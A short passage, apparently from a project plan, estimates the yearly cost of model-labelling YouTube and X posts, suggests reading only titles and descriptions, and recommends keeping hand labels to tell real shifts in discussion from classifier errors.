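A year would cost about $10,800, excluding software setup. Long YouTube transcripts would cost more to label than short posts, so the estimate assumes the model reads only titles and descriptions. If money ran short, the team could buy 5,000 X posts a month instead of 20,000 and save $75. It should keep the hand labels, because without them it couldn't tell a change in the discussion from a change in the classifier's errors.
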